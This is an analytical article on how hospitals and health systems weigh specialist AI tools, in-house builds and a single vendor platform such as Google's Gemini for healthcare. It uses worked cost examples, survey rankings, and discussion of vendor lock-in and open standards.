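Specialist tools are the easiest to try and to abandon. One health executive told Fierce Healthcare that working with "best-of-breed partners", meaning the best supplier for each job, was in the organisation's long-term interest. This approach suits a market in which the leading product changes every few months. But specialist tools tend to take on more functions. Forrester reports that Microsoft has expanded its Dragon Copilot into a broader platform for clinical, operational and billing work, so a hospital that buys a scribe today may be offered a platform for all its other work next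 year.

A hospital has the most control when it builds its own AI tools. In the pilot by Griot and colleagues, a European hospital ran an AI assistant on its own computers, so it didn't have to send patients' records to an outside model or pay by the token. But it did have to employ people who could build and maintain the assistant. A rural hospital with three IT staff can't do that, and it may lose little by waiting for its EHR vendor to offer one.

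### Should a health system choose one platform?

The best argument for a common platform is that a health system can connect its records, set access rules and build monitoring once for many tools, instead of repeating the work in every department. Gupta told theCUBE that the guardrails are the same whether a tool is for consumers, operations or clinical care. KevinMD's *Why GenAI pilots fail in health care and how to fix it* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that AI shows its real value only when it is used in dozens or hundreds of applications.

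The strength of this argument depends on the number of tools. Suppose each separate tool costs $200,000 to connect and review, while a platform costs $1 million to set up plus $50,000 for each tool.

- With 3 tools, separate purchases cost $600,000 and the platform $1.15 million.
- With 7 tools, they cost $1.4 million and $1.35 million.
- With 20 tools, they cost $4 million and $2 million.

The platform saves money from the seventh tool onwards. A health system that buys it hoping to run 20 tools, but finds only three worth keeping, will have spent $550,000 more than it needed to. "Think platform first" is therefore good advice for an organisation that knows it will use many tools, but risky for one still finding out whether AI helps.

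Gupta also exaggerates how much tools have in common. They can share access rules and spending limits, but a scribe and a diagnostic agent make different mistakes and need separate tests on local patients. In the example, if those tests raised the cost of each tool on the platform from $50,000 to $150,000, the platform would break even at 20 tools instead of seven.

Google's own survey gives only modest support to the idea that consolidation is the key to scaling. Among ten factors that helped companies move AI from pilot to production, "standardized tooling and platform consolidation" ranked last, at 36%. Security and compliance, which Google says unified platforms often provide, ranked first at 46%, followed by redesigned workflows at 43%. The differences are small, and a similar option, reducing the number of vendors and tools, got 39%, so the two may have split the votes. But if a single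 platform were the main difference between success and failure, consolidation should have ranked higher.

The main drawback of succeeding with a platform is dependence on its supplier. *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* (Pennic, 2026) presents the partner agents as a way to prevent lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays. The partner agents do help a hospital replace one specialist agent with another, and the choice of models lets it switch when a rival's model becomes better or cheaper. But neither makes it much easier to leave Google, which still runs the layer underneath.

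Leaving a platform could be a large project for an organisation with as many uses for it as Highmark has for Sidekick. If an engineer took two weeks to move each of 74 uses, the whole move would take 148 weeks of work, before any new safety tests. The supplier knows this, so at renewal it can raise its price by almost as much as the move would cost, and staying will still be cheaper for the customer.

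Open standards reduce the problem. *GoodRx Launches MCP Integration with Google Cloud Gemini for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the drug price company GoodRx connects to Gemini for healthcare through the Model Context Protocol, a shared way for AI systems to use outside tools and data. Other companies' agents can use the same protocol, so a hospital that changed platforms might be able to keep such a connection with little extra work. It would still have to move its custom skills, access rules and records of what its agents did.

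People outside the vendors also talk about platforms. On 17 November, the day after its article on Google's report, Healthcare Dive published an interview with Ritu Agarwal, a professor of information systems and health at Johns Hopkins University's business school. *From pilot to platform* (Hughes, 2026) is about how healthcare organisations can realise AI's potential, and its title describes the next stage as a move from pilots to platforms. That idea is broader than Google's product. A health system could have a common platform of shared data standards, one review process and one monitoring team, and still buy its tools from five companies.

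This looser kind of platform is probably the better starting point for most health systems. Much of the shared work, such as translating local laboratory codes, writing a test plan and deciding who can switch a tool off, is useful whichever supplier they choose. A large organisation with many tools and several record systems has more reason to add a commercial platform. It should first try the platform on one expensive job, such as Northwell's denied claims, and get a written right to export its skills and logs while Google still wants it as a reference customer.
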